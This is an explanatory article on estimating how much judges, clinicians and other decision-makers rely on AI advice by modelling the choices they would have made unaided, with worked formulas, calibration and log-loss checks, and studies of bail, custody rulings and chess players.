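# Predicting what a person would have decided without AI from their past decisions

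## Why the unaided choice has to be estimated

Judges, doctors and many other people now make final decisions after seeing an AI system's recommendation. Researchers want to know how much they rely on the advice, meaning how often they adopt the AI's answer when their own would have been different. Measuring this requires knowing what the person decided in each case and what they would have decided alone, called the *unaided choice*. The unaided choice is usually missing, because someone who sees the advice together with the case never makes a separate decision without it. One remedy is to fit a statistical model to decisions the same person made without AI and use its predictions in place of the missing choices. Economists have worked out some of the mathematics for much the same problem, estimating how many votes a television channel changed.

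Take a clinician who reads 100 scans with the AI's verdict displayed beside each one, and whose final report matches the verdict on 80. The *agreement rate* is 80%, which looks like heavy reliance. But two competent readers will agree on most scans without ever consulting each other. Suppose this clinician would have agreed with the AI on 60 of the scans anyway. That leaves 40 on which the advice could have changed anything, and it changed 20 of them. The share of such open cases in which the person adopts the advice is the *switching rate*, here 50%. Other clinicians could produce the same 80 matches in quite different ways:

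| Scans on which the clinician would have agreed anyway | Open scans | Scans the advice changed | Switching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 75 | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

Whether anyone can tell these clinicians apart depends on when the advice appears. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) distinguish two arrangements in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*. Under *sequential advice*, the person records an answer before seeing the recommendation and may then revise it, so an experimenter can count the revisions. Under *concurrent advice*, the recommendation arrives with the case and the person gives only one answer. If that answer matches the recommendation, the person may have given up their own view or may have already held the same one.

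The second group can be much larger. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI advice on urgent medical decisions, such as whether a patient needs a blood transfusion, and tracked when participants entered their answers. When the recommendation was correct, participants had already picked the right answer before it appeared in 88 instances, and switched from a wrong answer to the right one afterwards in only 15. In another 29, they gave their first answer after the recommendation appeared and were correct, so there is no way to tell whether the advice affected their choice. One participant described the advice as mostly "confirming what I planned already".

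### The switching rate as a formula

Write *A* for the observed agreement rate and *p* for the agreement rate to expect without advice. Cases in which the person would have agreed anyway contribute *p* to the total. Of the remaining 1 − *p*, the advice brings over a share *s*, the switching rate. So *A* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*, and solving for *s* gives

*s* = (*A* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

The clinician's switching rate is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Subtracting 0.6 removes the agreement that the advice did not cause, and dividing by 0.4 adjusts for how much the agreement could have risen. A clinician who goes from 90 matches out of 100 to 95 has the same switching rate as one who goes from 60 to 80, though the gain is a quarter as large.

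Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, prove this formula for what they call the persuasion rate, which is the share of people who act as a message urges among those who would not have done so without it. In their running example, Fox News and the Republican vote, the rate excludes viewers who would have voted Republican anyway, so it avoids counting "preaching to the converted". *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) points out that nobody ever observes both choices of one person on one occasion, but the formula needs only the two averages, *A* and *p*.

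The formula assumes that people whose own choice matches the advice keep it. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) sorts people into the already persuaded, the never persuadable, the persuadable and the contrarian, and the formula holds only if there are no contrarians. A contrarian clinician would intend to report a nodule, then decide against it because the AI reports one too. This is odd behaviour, though someone who thoroughly distrusts the software might show it. If it happened on 3 of the 60 scans, clinicians must have switched to reporting a nodule on 23 of the other 40 for the total to reach 80. The true switching rate would then be 23/40, or 57.5%, where the formula gives 50%. Contrarians always make the formula's estimate too low, and Tian and Pearl (2013) show in *Probabilities of Causation* that it is still a valid lower bound, provided *A* and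 *p* are themselves right.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) provides real values from a trial in bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a scoring system recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of cases, but the researchers could compute it for all of them. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge saw it and 69.9% of the time otherwise. Applying the formula to these figures gives a switching rate of about 19%. The 5.6-point rise in agreement has a standard error of 2.0 points, so switching rates from roughly 6% to 32% are compatible with the data. The estimate suggests that the judge mostly decided independently, even though about three in four decisions matched the recommendation.

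In that trial, *p* came from a control group of cases. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, similarly used control groups of people. They pooled ten datasets, from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection, and in four of them participants had never recorded a first answer. For each case in those four, they took the share of unadvised participants who disagreed with the AI as the potential for change, then divided the actual change among advised participants by that share to get the switching rate. Across all ten datasets, human and AI disagreed in about 33% of cases, and people then adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Most of the agreement in these datasets therefore did not depend on advice. Where the control group agreed with the AI unanimously, Berger and colleagues entered a rate of zero, which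 is debatable because with *p* = 1 the formula divides by zero and the rate is undefined.

### Where the person's own answer goes missing

The switching rate is also what reliance means in the most careful definition on offer for AI advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define it as the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the human's own:

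reliance = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ human's own).

The definition is neutral about whether relying is wise. In this framework, a person over-relies only if their rate exceeds that of an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information. A switching rate of 50% might be too high or too low, depending on how good the AI is.

The framework assumes that the human's own prediction is available. In the worked example, 200 people each judge 20 defendants alone and then again with AI assistance, which yields 4,000 pairs of answers. Guo and colleagues say the framework still applies when one person both forms the recommendation and makes the final decision, but they warn that the measurement goes wrong if that person anchors on the AI without thinking the case through. This can happen under concurrent advice, where the human's own prediction has to be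 redefined slightly as the answer the person would have given without the AI.

Laboratory researchers mostly avoid the difficulty by collecting people's first answers before showing them the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used this sequential design and 4 gave the advice concurrently (some did both). The imbalance is partly due to selection, because the review included only studies with objective measures of *appropriate* reliance, and several of those measures require a first answer. By contrast, *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* (Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed eleven studies of AI for lung cancer screening. Ten tested concurrent use, and only one also tested having the radiologist read the scan alone before rereading it with the AI's findings.

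That arrangement exists outside research, and *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* reports that many approved products follow it. But a first reading helps a later analyst only if somebody stored it, and there is pressure to skip that reading because, as Tejeda and colleagues observe, showing the recommendation at once simplifies the work and can save time.

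*Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* reports on one hospital's use of software that detects bleeding in the brain. On the day and late shifts, radiologists had the AI result immediately and issued a final report straight away, so there is no record of what they would have decided without it. After midnight, residents wrote preliminary reports without the AI, and a senior radiologist brought in its results the next morning. The night reports therefore show what particular residents decide on their own, and can be used to predict what those residents would have written by day without the AI.

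Researchers could require everyone to answer before seeing the AI's advice, but this may change the behaviour they want to measure. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which laypeople predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, and others saw it only after committing to an answer. Those who answered first came closer to the appropriate level of reliance on the AI. This was a single experiment with crowd workers, and the original investigators had found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. But if the effect is real, the rate at which people change their first answers after seeing the advice does not apply to people who see the advice from the start.

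### What a person model supplies

A control group gives *p* for the average participant, but it does not show what a particular radiologist would have done, and an ordinary hospital or court may not have a control group. The alternative is a *person model*, a statistical model fitted to earlier unaided decisions that gives the probability of each choice a particular person might make on a given case. Its predictions for the cases decided with AI form the *predicted baseline*, which gives *p*.

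Suppose we estimate *p* from three scans. On the first, the AI reports a nodule, and the person model gives a 90% chance that this clinician would have reported one too, so the chance of a match is 0.9. On the second, the AI reports nothing, and the model gives a 70% chance that the clinician would have reported a nodule, so the chance of a match is 0.3. On the third, the AI reports a nodule, and the model gives a 60% chance that the clinician would have done the same, so the chance of a match is 0.6. For these scans, *p* is the average of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, which is 0.6.

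Tejeda and colleagues studied people who classified blurred photographs in alternating blocks with and without AI help. They used the unaided blocks to estimate each person's ability and each picture's difficulty, and inferred how often people switched to the AI's answer from a model that treats the unaided choice as an unobserved step. The inferred reliance was qualitatively similar to the reliance they observed directly in a separate experiment, where people answered on their own before seeing the AI's advice.

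The unaided choice should be estimated as a probability, even though the clinician would have written one report or the other, partly because people are inconsistent. Geppert and colleagues note that the same reader's measurements of a lung nodule vary substantially from one occasion to the next, so even a perfect record of someone's habits would not settle every borderline scan. Guessing a single outcome for each scan also distorts the total. Suppose the clinician has a 60% chance of matching the AI on each of 100 scans. A match is the most likely outcome every time, so guessing would make *p* 100% and leave no open cases. Adding up the probabilities gives the correct figure of 60 expected matches.

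The probability might express only the analyst's ignorance of some fact that fixed the choice, or the choice might be partly random even with every cause in place. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) develops the second view. In its models, once all the causes are fixed, the outcome with the treatment and the outcome without it are independent draws. If we apply this to the clinician and treat the 100 scans as alike, the advised choice matches the AI with probability 80% whatever the unaided choice would have been. The clinician then switches to the AI's answer on 32 of the 40 open scans and away from it on 12 of the 60 matching ones, so the total is again 80. The formula's *A* and *p* are the same as before, but the switching rate is now 80%.

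Both figures are consistent with the data. The lower one assumes that the clinician forms a view, compares it with the advice, and has no reason to reconsider when the two agree. That seems the better description of most advice-taking, and Tejeda et al. and Berger et al. both adopt it. But it is an assumption about how people decide, and *A* and *p* alone are not enough to confirm it.

No single outcome can refute a forecast of 70%, so probabilities are usually judged by their *calibration* over many cases. A model is well calibrated if the choices it gives a 70% probability occur about 70% of the time. Suppose the model gave this clinician a 70% chance of reporting a nodule on each of 50 old scans. The clinician should have reported one on about 35 of them. If the count is 45, the model underestimates how readily this person reports nodules. The test has to use decisions that were not used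 to fit the model, because almost any model can be made to look good on the data it was fitted to.

### The premises of the inference

Attributing agreement above the predicted baseline to the AI's advice requires four premises, in addition to the assumption that people keep a choice when the AI agrees with it.

- The old decisions were unaided. If the clinician already had some AI tool when writing the earlier reports, part of the tool's influence is inside the baseline.
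- The person has not changed. A resident's night reports from the first year of training describe a first-year resident.
- The data include the case facts the person acted on. A doctor who has spoken to the patient may know something that appears in no field of the database.
- The model's errors are unrelated to the advice. It is not enough for them to cancel out over all cases.

The fourth premise is the least obvious, because it can fail even when the model passes the calibration test. Suppose the person model gives a 50% chance that a clinician will report a nodule on each of 100 scans, and the clinician, working alone, would report one on 50. The AI also reports nodules on 50, so the expected agreement is 50%. But the clinician and the AI both look at the image, which the model does not include, so they would have agreed on 80 scans without any advice. If the clinician then sees the advice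 and never switches, *A* is 80%, but the formula takes *p* as 50% and gives a switching rate of 60%.

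## Learning one person's decision rule from their own record

Whether these premises hold depends partly on how researchers build the person model. The most direct method uses only the person's own record. An analyst collects the person's past cases and decisions, chooses which recorded facts to use, fits a rule that turns those facts into a probability, and tests the rule on the person's later decisions.

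### A rule for one judge

Suppose a judge has made 400 bail decisions without AI, each time ordering either cash bail or release without a deposit. The analyst fits the rule to the first 300 decisions and keeps the last 100 for testing. Splitting by date is usually a stricter test than choosing the test cases at random, and it is closer to the real task of predicting decisions from earlier ones.

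The rule may only use facts that the judge knew before deciding. If possible, the analyst should include the facts that feed the AI's recommendation, so that the rule's errors are not correlated with that recommendation. But each added fact makes the rule more likely to fit a coincidence, and 300 decisions are enough to support only a handful of facts.

Say the analyst settles on two: *V*, which is 1 if the charge is violent and 0 otherwise, and *M*, the number of court dates the defendant has missed. A *logistic regression* adds up the facts, each with its own weight, and converts the total into a probability. Writing *q* for the probability of cash bail, the fitted rule might be

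ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = −2 + 1.5*V* + *M*.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. For a non-violent charge and no missed dates, the right side is −2, which makes *q* 12%. For a violent charge and one missed date, the right side is 0.5, which makes *q* 62%. Each missed date multiplies the odds of cash bail by about 2.7, and a violent charge multiplies them by about 4.5.

The computer finds the three numbers by minimising the *log loss*. For a single decision, this is −ln of the probability the rule gave to the judge's actual choice. The loss is 0.11 if the rule gave that choice a 90% chance, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 3.00 if it gave 5%. The aim is to reproduce the judge's choices, mistakes included, so a rule that made wiser bail decisions than the judge could still be a poor person model.

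### Why the percentage correct is not enough

Suppose that in 40 of the 100 later cases, the charge is violent and the defendant has missed one court date, and the judge, working alone, orders cash bail in 25 of them. The other 60 cases have neither feature, and the judge orders cash bail in 5. If the AI would recommend cash bail in all of the 40 and release in all of the 60, the judge's decisions would match its recommendations in 25 + 55 = 80 cases. A good person model should predict a number close to 80.

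| Forecast | Chance of cash bail in the 40 cases | Chance in the 60 cases | Choices predicted correctly | Average log loss | Expected matches with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall rate | 30% | 30% | 70% | 0.61 | 54 |
| Fitted rule | 62% | 12% | 80% | 0.44 | 78 |
| Overconfident rule | 95% | 12% | 80% | 0.64 | 91 |

Using the overall rate means predicting release, the judge's majority choice, every time. This is correct in 70% of cases without using any information about the individual cases. A person model that predicts 70% of this judge's decisions is no more accurate, so any accuracy figure should at least be compared with the accuracy of always predicting the majority choice.

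The fitted rule and the overconfident one both predict 80% of cases correctly, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% each probability falls. But under the overconfident rule, the advice appears able to change only 9 cases, when it could really change 20. The difference shows up in log loss, because the overconfident rule gave a 5% chance to each of 15 releases that did happen. These raise its average loss above that of a forecast that ignores the facts.

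A calibration check would also reveal the overconfidence, since the choices that the rule put at 95% occurred only 62.5% of the time. But as with the clinician who never switched, calibration is not enough. The forecast of 30% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, yet its expected agreement is 26 cases too low. The model also has to distinguish the cases that the judge treats differently. Log loss reflects both qualities, and when it is high, a calibration check helps to find the problem. Both measures are less informative on small test sets. Even under a perfect rule, the count of 25 in 40 would typically vary by about 3 in either direction.

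A model can beat the majority choice without learning anything specific to this judge. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) uses a stricter comparison for models of eight elite chess players. It tests each player's model on that player's games that were kept out of training, and compares its log loss with that of a general model and the other seven players' models. If the others do equally well, the personal model has only learned how strong players move. A general rule that predicts someone well can still supply *p*, but then there is no need to fit a separate model for each person.

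### Twenty judgements per person

In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) had participants use five facts about a person (age, years of education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours) to guess whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After each participant had made only 20 guesses without AI, the researchers fitted a *decision tree*, a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction, to those guesses. The first question might be whether the person has more than 12 years of education and, if so, the next might be whether they work more than 40 hours a week.

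Because 20 guesses are few, Ma and colleagues let participants correct the result. In a first study with 20 people, half edited the tree itself and half edited a list of if-then rules derived from it. Seven of the ten who saw the tree said it could not represent how they decided. One explained that he sometimes looked at age first and sometimes at education. The researchers therefore used the list from then on.

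They then asked 30 online participants to make 20 guesses, revise their rules, and make 20 more guesses, all without AI. The original trees predicted 77.5% of the second batch, and the revised rules predicted 80.7%. The difference, less than one guess per person, was not statistically significant.

Ma and colleagues do not report how well the majority choice would have done. But another group of unaided participants later judged the same second batch and got 72% right, so a forecast that always predicted the correct answer, using no information about the individual, would have matched about 72% of guesses. The personal models seem to beat this by about 5 points before revision and 9 after it, which is respectable for 20 observations.

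The trees are less suited to supplying probabilities. Ma and colleagues used the standard settings of their software, which let a tree keep branching until each end point contains guesses of only one kind. As a result, almost every prediction has a probability of 100%, although more than a fifth are wrong. A single wrong prediction made at 100% makes the log loss infinite. To use these trees for a predicted baseline, an analyst would have to make their probabilities less extreme, for instance by replacing 100% with the 77.5% success rate on new guesses.

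#### Estimating the chance of being correct

What Ma and colleagues wanted from the trees was the chance that a person would judge a new case *correctly*. Their method finds the ten most similar cases in a dataset where the true incomes are known. The participant has never judged these cases, so the person model fills in the likely answers. The estimate is

chance of being correct = average over the ten cases of [*w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × 0.5], where *w* = 2 / (2 + *d*).

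Here *c* is 1 if the predicted answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *d* measures how much the old case differs from the new one. An identical case has a weight of 1, while a very different one contributes close to 0.5 whether the prediction is right or wrong. Suppose the model predicts eight of the ten cases correctly, and each case has a weight of 0.75. The eight contribute 0.875 each and the other two 0.125 each, so the estimate is 72.5%, below the raw accuracy of 80%.

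Across the 30 participants, the average estimate correlated with actual accuracy at *r* = 0.482, which corresponds to about 23% of the variation between people. Noise limited how high this correlation could be, because accuracy was measured on only 20 cases. Luck alone could spread the scores by up to about 10 points, and the spread among unaided participants in the later experiment was only 11, so no method could have come near a correlation of 1. In cases where either the person or the AI was right, but not both, Ma and colleagues' estimates identified the right one 76.4% of the time. A simpler rule, choosing the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70%, did so 66.7% of the time.

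The main experiment, with 293 people, used these estimates to decide how to present the AI's advice. One version displayed the person's and the AI's chances of being correct side by side. Another asked people to answer first whenever they were more likely than the AI to be right, and a third gave them an explanation but no recommendation in those cases. Final accuracy was between 75% and 77% in these three versions, compared with 72% both for people who saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence and for people working alone. Only the version that asked people to answer first was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence.

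Ma and colleagues measured trust in this experiment by the agreement rate, which they acknowledge cannot separate following the AI from happening to agree with it. Unaided participants agreed with the AI on about 80% of the cases it got right. The researchers had 20 unaided guesses and a fitted rule for every participant, so they could have predicted how often each person would have agreed with the AI without its help. They do suggest using the person models to predict when people and the AI will agree, but for the purpose of choosing what help to offer.

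### Thirteen French judges

Courts hold much longer records of decisions with real consequences. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, analysed 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on whether a child should live with the mother, the father or both in turn. He trained separate models for 13 presiding judges, who had between 308 and 824 rulings each, and a general model on the other judges' 11,975 rulings. A language model, Llama 3.3, read the judgments and filled in a list of facts, such as what each parent had asked for, what the child wanted, any history of abuse, and the parents' work and housing. Zambrano then used three standard machine-learning methods to predict the ruling from these facts.

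The best single-judge model reached an F1 score of 92.85%, against 82.63% for the best general model. The F1 score for each outcome is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where *precision* is the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that were right, and *recall* is the share of actual rulings with that outcome that the model found. Zambrano averages the three outcomes' scores with equal weight, so shared custody counts as much as living with the mother, although it makes up only a tenth of the rulings.

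The score of 92.85% comes from 63 test rulings by one judge, of which the model predicted 60 correctly. That is far better than always predicting the most common outcome, custody for the mother, which would have been right for 41. But only seven of the 63 rulings ordered shared custody, and one more mistake among those seven would have lowered the score to about 90%.

The ten-point gap is not a like-for-like comparison, because the general model's 82.63% comes from other judges' cases and a different machine-learning method. Zambrano also ran the models on the same rulings, in a second run with a different mix of training examples. In that run, with the method that had produced the record result, the star judge's own model scored 86.54% and the general model scored 88.59%. The personal model beat the general one for all 13 judges with one method and for 9 with each of the other two. Its average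 advantage was 3 to 6 points, depending on the method.

This still suggests that judges have personal habits that a model can learn, but the results are very noisy. One judge's model scored 92% on a second judge's 72 test rulings, while the second judge's own model scored 85%.

#### Siblings and hindsight

One possible source of error is how the study divides its data. A case can involve several children, each with a separate ruling, and cases average nearly two rulings. Each judge's test set contains exactly 20% of the rulings, rounded up, and Zambrano describes no step that keeps siblings together. If the split was random and a ruling about one of two siblings was in the test set, there was an 80% chance that the other's ruling was in the training data. Most of the facts are identical for the two children, and the outcome is often the same, so the model could predict the test ruling correctly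 by matching it to the sibling's.

This would especially favour the personal models. When Zambrano tested the general model on one of the 13 judges, it had been trained on none of that judge's cases, whereas the judge's own model could have been trained on siblings of many of the test children. An advantage of 3 to 6 points might come partly or wholly from this overlap. Keeping each family's cases together, in either the training set or the test set, would show whether it does. Zambrano mentions no split by date either, so the scores do not show how well a model trained on a judge's early rulings would predict the later ones.

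Another problem is that the facts come from judgments written after the decision. A judge who has decided in favour of the mother will probably write more about the father's failings than one who has decided against her. Zambrano checked the extracted outcomes by hand for a sample of 500 rulings, but did not check the extracted facts. The model may therefore be using the justification for a decision to predict that same decision.

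Zambrano's own tests make this less worrying for some facts than for others. Removing everything about abuse, neglect and parental fitness changed most scores only slightly. Removing the parents' requests and the child's wishes lowered F1 by up to 30 points. This information is mostly legitimate to use for prediction, because parents file their requests before the judge rules and French judges are not allowed to grant what nobody has requested. Removing practical facts such as housing and work lowered F1 by up to 20 points for one judge, and a judgment might mention such details only when they support the result.

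The models would also need a correction before they could supply a predicted baseline. Zambrano rebalanced the training data so that each outcome made up roughly a third, to keep the models from favouring the most common one. Rebalancing can improve the F1 score, but it distorts the predicted probabilities. One general model predicted shared custody in 373 of 2,376 test rulings, although judges had ordered it in only 238.

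The usual remedy is to multiply each probability by the outcome's true share divided by its share in the rebalanced data, then rescale the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance to custody for the mother and a 50% chance to shared custody. Their true shares are 67.3% and 10.5%, and their rebalanced shares are 34% and 33%. The weights are then 0.5 × 67.3/34 = 0.99 and 0.5 × 10.5/33 = 0.16, so the corrected chance of shared custody is 0.16/(0.99 + 0.16), or about 14%.

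#### The ban on profiling judges

Zambrano gives the 13 judges invented names because French law makes it a crime to profile real ones. The law's wording, in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional practices. According to Zambrano, the ban has applied since March 2019, and the maximum penalty is five years in prison and a €300,000 fine.

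To comply, Zambrano separated the parts of each document that name the judge from the parts that give the outcome. One process replaced every name with a seven-letter French word, and another extracted the outcome. Zambrano then used the document's file name to link the outcome to the replacement word, so no table joined a real name to a ruling. Whether this satisfies the law is debatable. Zambrano still used real names to group the rulings by judge, and the paper lists each judge's court, years of activity and number of cases, which could help someone identify the judges.

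A researcher who openly fitted a model to a named French judge's past decisions would risk prosecution, because the model would predict the judge's professional practices. A study of how far a French judge relies on AI would need to use pseudonyms or a different method.

### How much data a personal model needs

Online chess provides far longer records than any court. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020, final version 2022), McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues started with Maia, a neural network trained on millions of human games to predict the move a typical player of a given strength will make. They trained it further on one player's games at a time and compared each personal model with the version of Maia closest to that player's strength.

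| Games by the player | General model | Personal model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

Training the network on one person's games made its predictions worse with 1,000 games and began to help with 5,000. The 4-point gain that McIlroy-Young and colleagues emphasise required about 20,000. They suspect that with 1,000 games the network overfitted, treating chance patterns in the small sample as the person's habits.

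They took more care than Zambrano to check that the models weren't just recognizing familiar cases. Chess players repeat their openings, so the same positions can appear in both training and test games. The researchers therefore ignored the first ten moves of each game (five by each player) and tested the models on positions that had never occurred in training. The personal models kept their advantage on these positions. The researchers also held back each player's games from the final month, and the results on those games were much the same.

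The personal models also gave higher probabilities to the moves people actually played. McIlroy-Young and colleagues report a *perplexity* of 1.95 for the personal models, against 2.15 for the general model. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average log loss, so lower is better and the minimum is 1. However, they also report a perplexity of 0.92 for opening moves, which is impossible. The figures may be average log losses instead, but the personal models do better either way.

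A gain of a few points per move can still distinguish a player over many moves. Given 100 games by an unknown player, the researchers could pick the right person out of 400 in 98% of attempts by finding the personal model that best predicted the moves. Combining many cases also helps with estimating reliance. Because *p* is an average over many cases, a model can estimate it well even when each choice is hard to predict, provided the model's errors are unrelated to the advice.

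#### Fewer games from the player, more from others

In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) present Maia4All, a system that needs fewer games from the player. They first adapt a newer general model, Maia-2, to a set of "prototype" players of all strengths, using up to about 2,500 games from each. For each prototype, the system learns an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents how that person plays. For a new player, a second network finds the prototypes with the most similar moves and blends their embeddings into a starting embedding. Training then adjusts only the new player's embedding.

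With 20 games from the new player, Maia4All predicted 53.2% of moves, compared with 51.5% for the general model. With 500 games it reached 53.7%. With 20 games, perplexity fell from 4.53 to 4.30, so the typical probability the model gave to the move played rose from about 22% to 23%. When Tang and colleagues skipped the prototypes and trained Maia-2 directly on the 20 games, accuracy was 51.9%. The tests used the last positions each player faced in 2023, so the models were predicting later decisions.

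Tang and colleagues contrast the 20 games their system needs from a new player with the 5,000 that earlier personal models required, but their system also needs thousands of games from each of many other people. The approach is related to partial pooling, which estimates each person's tendencies from a weighted mix of their own record and the group's. Improving the general model can also raise accuracy considerably. Hanna cites a move-matching accuracy of 57.1% for Maia-3, the next version, which is as high as that of most personal models in the table, although the test games were different.

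Models remain hard to personalise for some players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues could not obtain the same gains for grandmasters. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, learned embeddings for 16 historical champions, but this raised average accuracy only from 45.0% to 45.5%, and predictions for three of the champions got slightly worse. They argue that accuracy is an unfair test because people's play varies naturally, and propose comparing the overall distribution of a player's moves with the model's. When they added a search procedure that looks several moves ahead, the distributions became more alike, but accuracy fell to 26.3%.

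Accuracy does penalise natural variation, but an overall resemblance is too weak a standard for measuring reliance. A model could predict cash bail as often as a judge orders it but for the wrong defendants, which would give a misleading *p*. Log loss allows for variation while still scoring the predicted probability in each case.

These numbers do not apply directly to courts or hospitals. A chess player often chooses among dozens of legal moves in a position nobody has seen before, and the networks have a vast number of parameters. The bail rule had two possible outcomes and three parameters, so it needs far less data. But even 20 games contain about 800 decisions, more than all but one of the 13 French judges had on record. An analyst with 300 rulings should therefore fit both a general model and a personal one, and prefer the personal one only if it has a lower log loss on the judge's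 later decisions.

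## Combining one person's record with other people's

Zambrano compared a general model, which treats all judges as interchangeable, with separate models that each use only one judge's rulings. A *hierarchical model* uses partial pooling, which falls between these extremes. It assumes that judges differ but cluster around a common average, so the group's record can fill gaps in one judge's.

### How much a person's own record counts

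Leave the facts of each case aside for now and consider only how often a judge releases defendants. Suppose judges release 70% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between judges, and one judge released 10 of 20 past defendants. The judge's own record points to 50% and the group's to 70%. Partial pooling takes a weighted average:

estimate = *w* × own rate + (1 − *w*) × group rate.

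The best weight depends on how far each rate tends to be from the judge's true rate. The own rate is off by luck, with variance *s*²/*n*, where *s*² is the variance of a single decision and *n* is the number of cases. The group rate is off because this judge is not the average judge, and the variance of that error is *t*², the variance between people. The two errors are unrelated, so the expected squared error of the weighted average is

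*w*²*s*²/*n* + (1 − *w*)²*t*².

This is smallest when *ws*²/*n* = (1 − *w*)*t*², which gives

*w* = *n* / (*n* + *s*²/*t*²).

In the example, *t*² is 0.1² = 0.01. A judge with a true release rate of *r* has a single-decision variance of *r*(1 − *r*), which averages 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.20 across judges. The ratio *s*²/*t*² is therefore 20, so the group's average counts as much as 20 of the judge's own decisions. With 20 cases, the judge's own rate and the group's average have equal weight, and the estimate is 60%. If the judge had released 50% of 200 cases, the weight on the judge's own rate would be 200/220, or 91%, and the estimate would be 52%.

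In practice, the analyst also has to estimate *t*², the variance between judges' true rates. The raw rates vary more than the true rates because of chance. With 20 cases per judge, the raw rates would have a variance of 0.01 + 0.20/20 = 0.02, so half of their variance would be noise. Software for hierarchical models estimates *t*², the group average and each judge's rate together. With only a handful of judges, it cannot estimate *t*² well, so the right amount of pooling is also uncertain.

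### False differences in reliance

Suppose the judge would release 50% of defendants without AI. The AI always recommends release, and the judge now agrees 80% of the time. The true switching rate is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 60%, but the pooled baseline of 60% gives (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 50%. For a lenient judge, the pooled baseline is too low, so the estimated switching rate is too high. The table shows three judges who each released their true share of 20 past defendants and all have the same true switching rate.

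| Judge | True release rate | Pooled baseline | Agreement with the AI | True switching rate | Estimated switching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 88% | 60% | 60% |
| Lenient | 90% | 80% | 96% | 60% | 80% |

The judges differ only in how severe they were before they had the AI, but a researcher might wrongly conclude from the last column that severe judges resist the AI and lenient ones defer to it. If the AI always recommended detention instead, the severe judge would appear the most reliant.

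People usually defend pooling because it reduces the average error. With 20 cases per judge, a judge's own rate and the group rate each have a typical error of 10 points, while the pooled estimate has a typical error of 7. But the benefit varies by judge. Pooling halves the error for a judge whose true rate is 70%, from about 10 points to 5. For a judge whose true rate is 50%, the error is between 11 and 12 points with or without pooling, and for judges even further from the group rate, pooling increases the error.

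A better argument for pooling is that the analyst never knows a judge's true rate. Many judges who released 10 of 20 defendants are usually more lenient than that and had a harsh run by chance. In the example, the true rates of these judges average 60%, which is exactly the pooled estimate. If they switch in 60% of open cases, they will agree with an AI that always recommends release 84% of the time. An analyst who used their own records as the baseline would calculate a switching rate of (0.84 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 68%. Judges who released 18 of 20 have true rates averaging 80%, so with the same switching rate they will agree 92% of the time, and the calculation from their own records would give (0.92 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 20%. Using separate records therefore also creates a false difference, which is larger in this example and makes the apparently severe judges look more reliant on the AI.

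Pooling is therefore the better default when records are short, but a correlation between estimated reliance and earlier severity is weak evidence for any conclusion. Longer records help most. With 200 past cases per judge, the estimated switching rates for the severe and lenient judges in the table would be about 58% and 66%, rather than 50% and 80%. The analyst can also pool each judge with similar colleagues, such as those at the same court, if their rates are in fact closer together.

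### When people weigh the facts differently

Judges can also differ in how they respond to particular facts. The bail rule for one judge had a weight for a violent charge, *V*, and another for missed court dates, *M*. A hierarchical version gives every judge *j* a personal set of numbers:

ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*V* + *c*ⱼ*M*.

Here *a*ⱼ is the judge's general severity, while *b*ⱼ and *c*ⱼ, called *slopes*, measure how strongly the judge responds to each fact. The model pulls all three towards the group's averages. Suppose those averages are −2, 1.5 and 1, and one judge has average values except for a slope of 2.5 for violent charges. If a defendant has a violent charge and one missed date, this judge has an 82% chance of ordering cash bail, compared with 62% for the average judge. If the defendant has neither, the chance is 12% for both judges.

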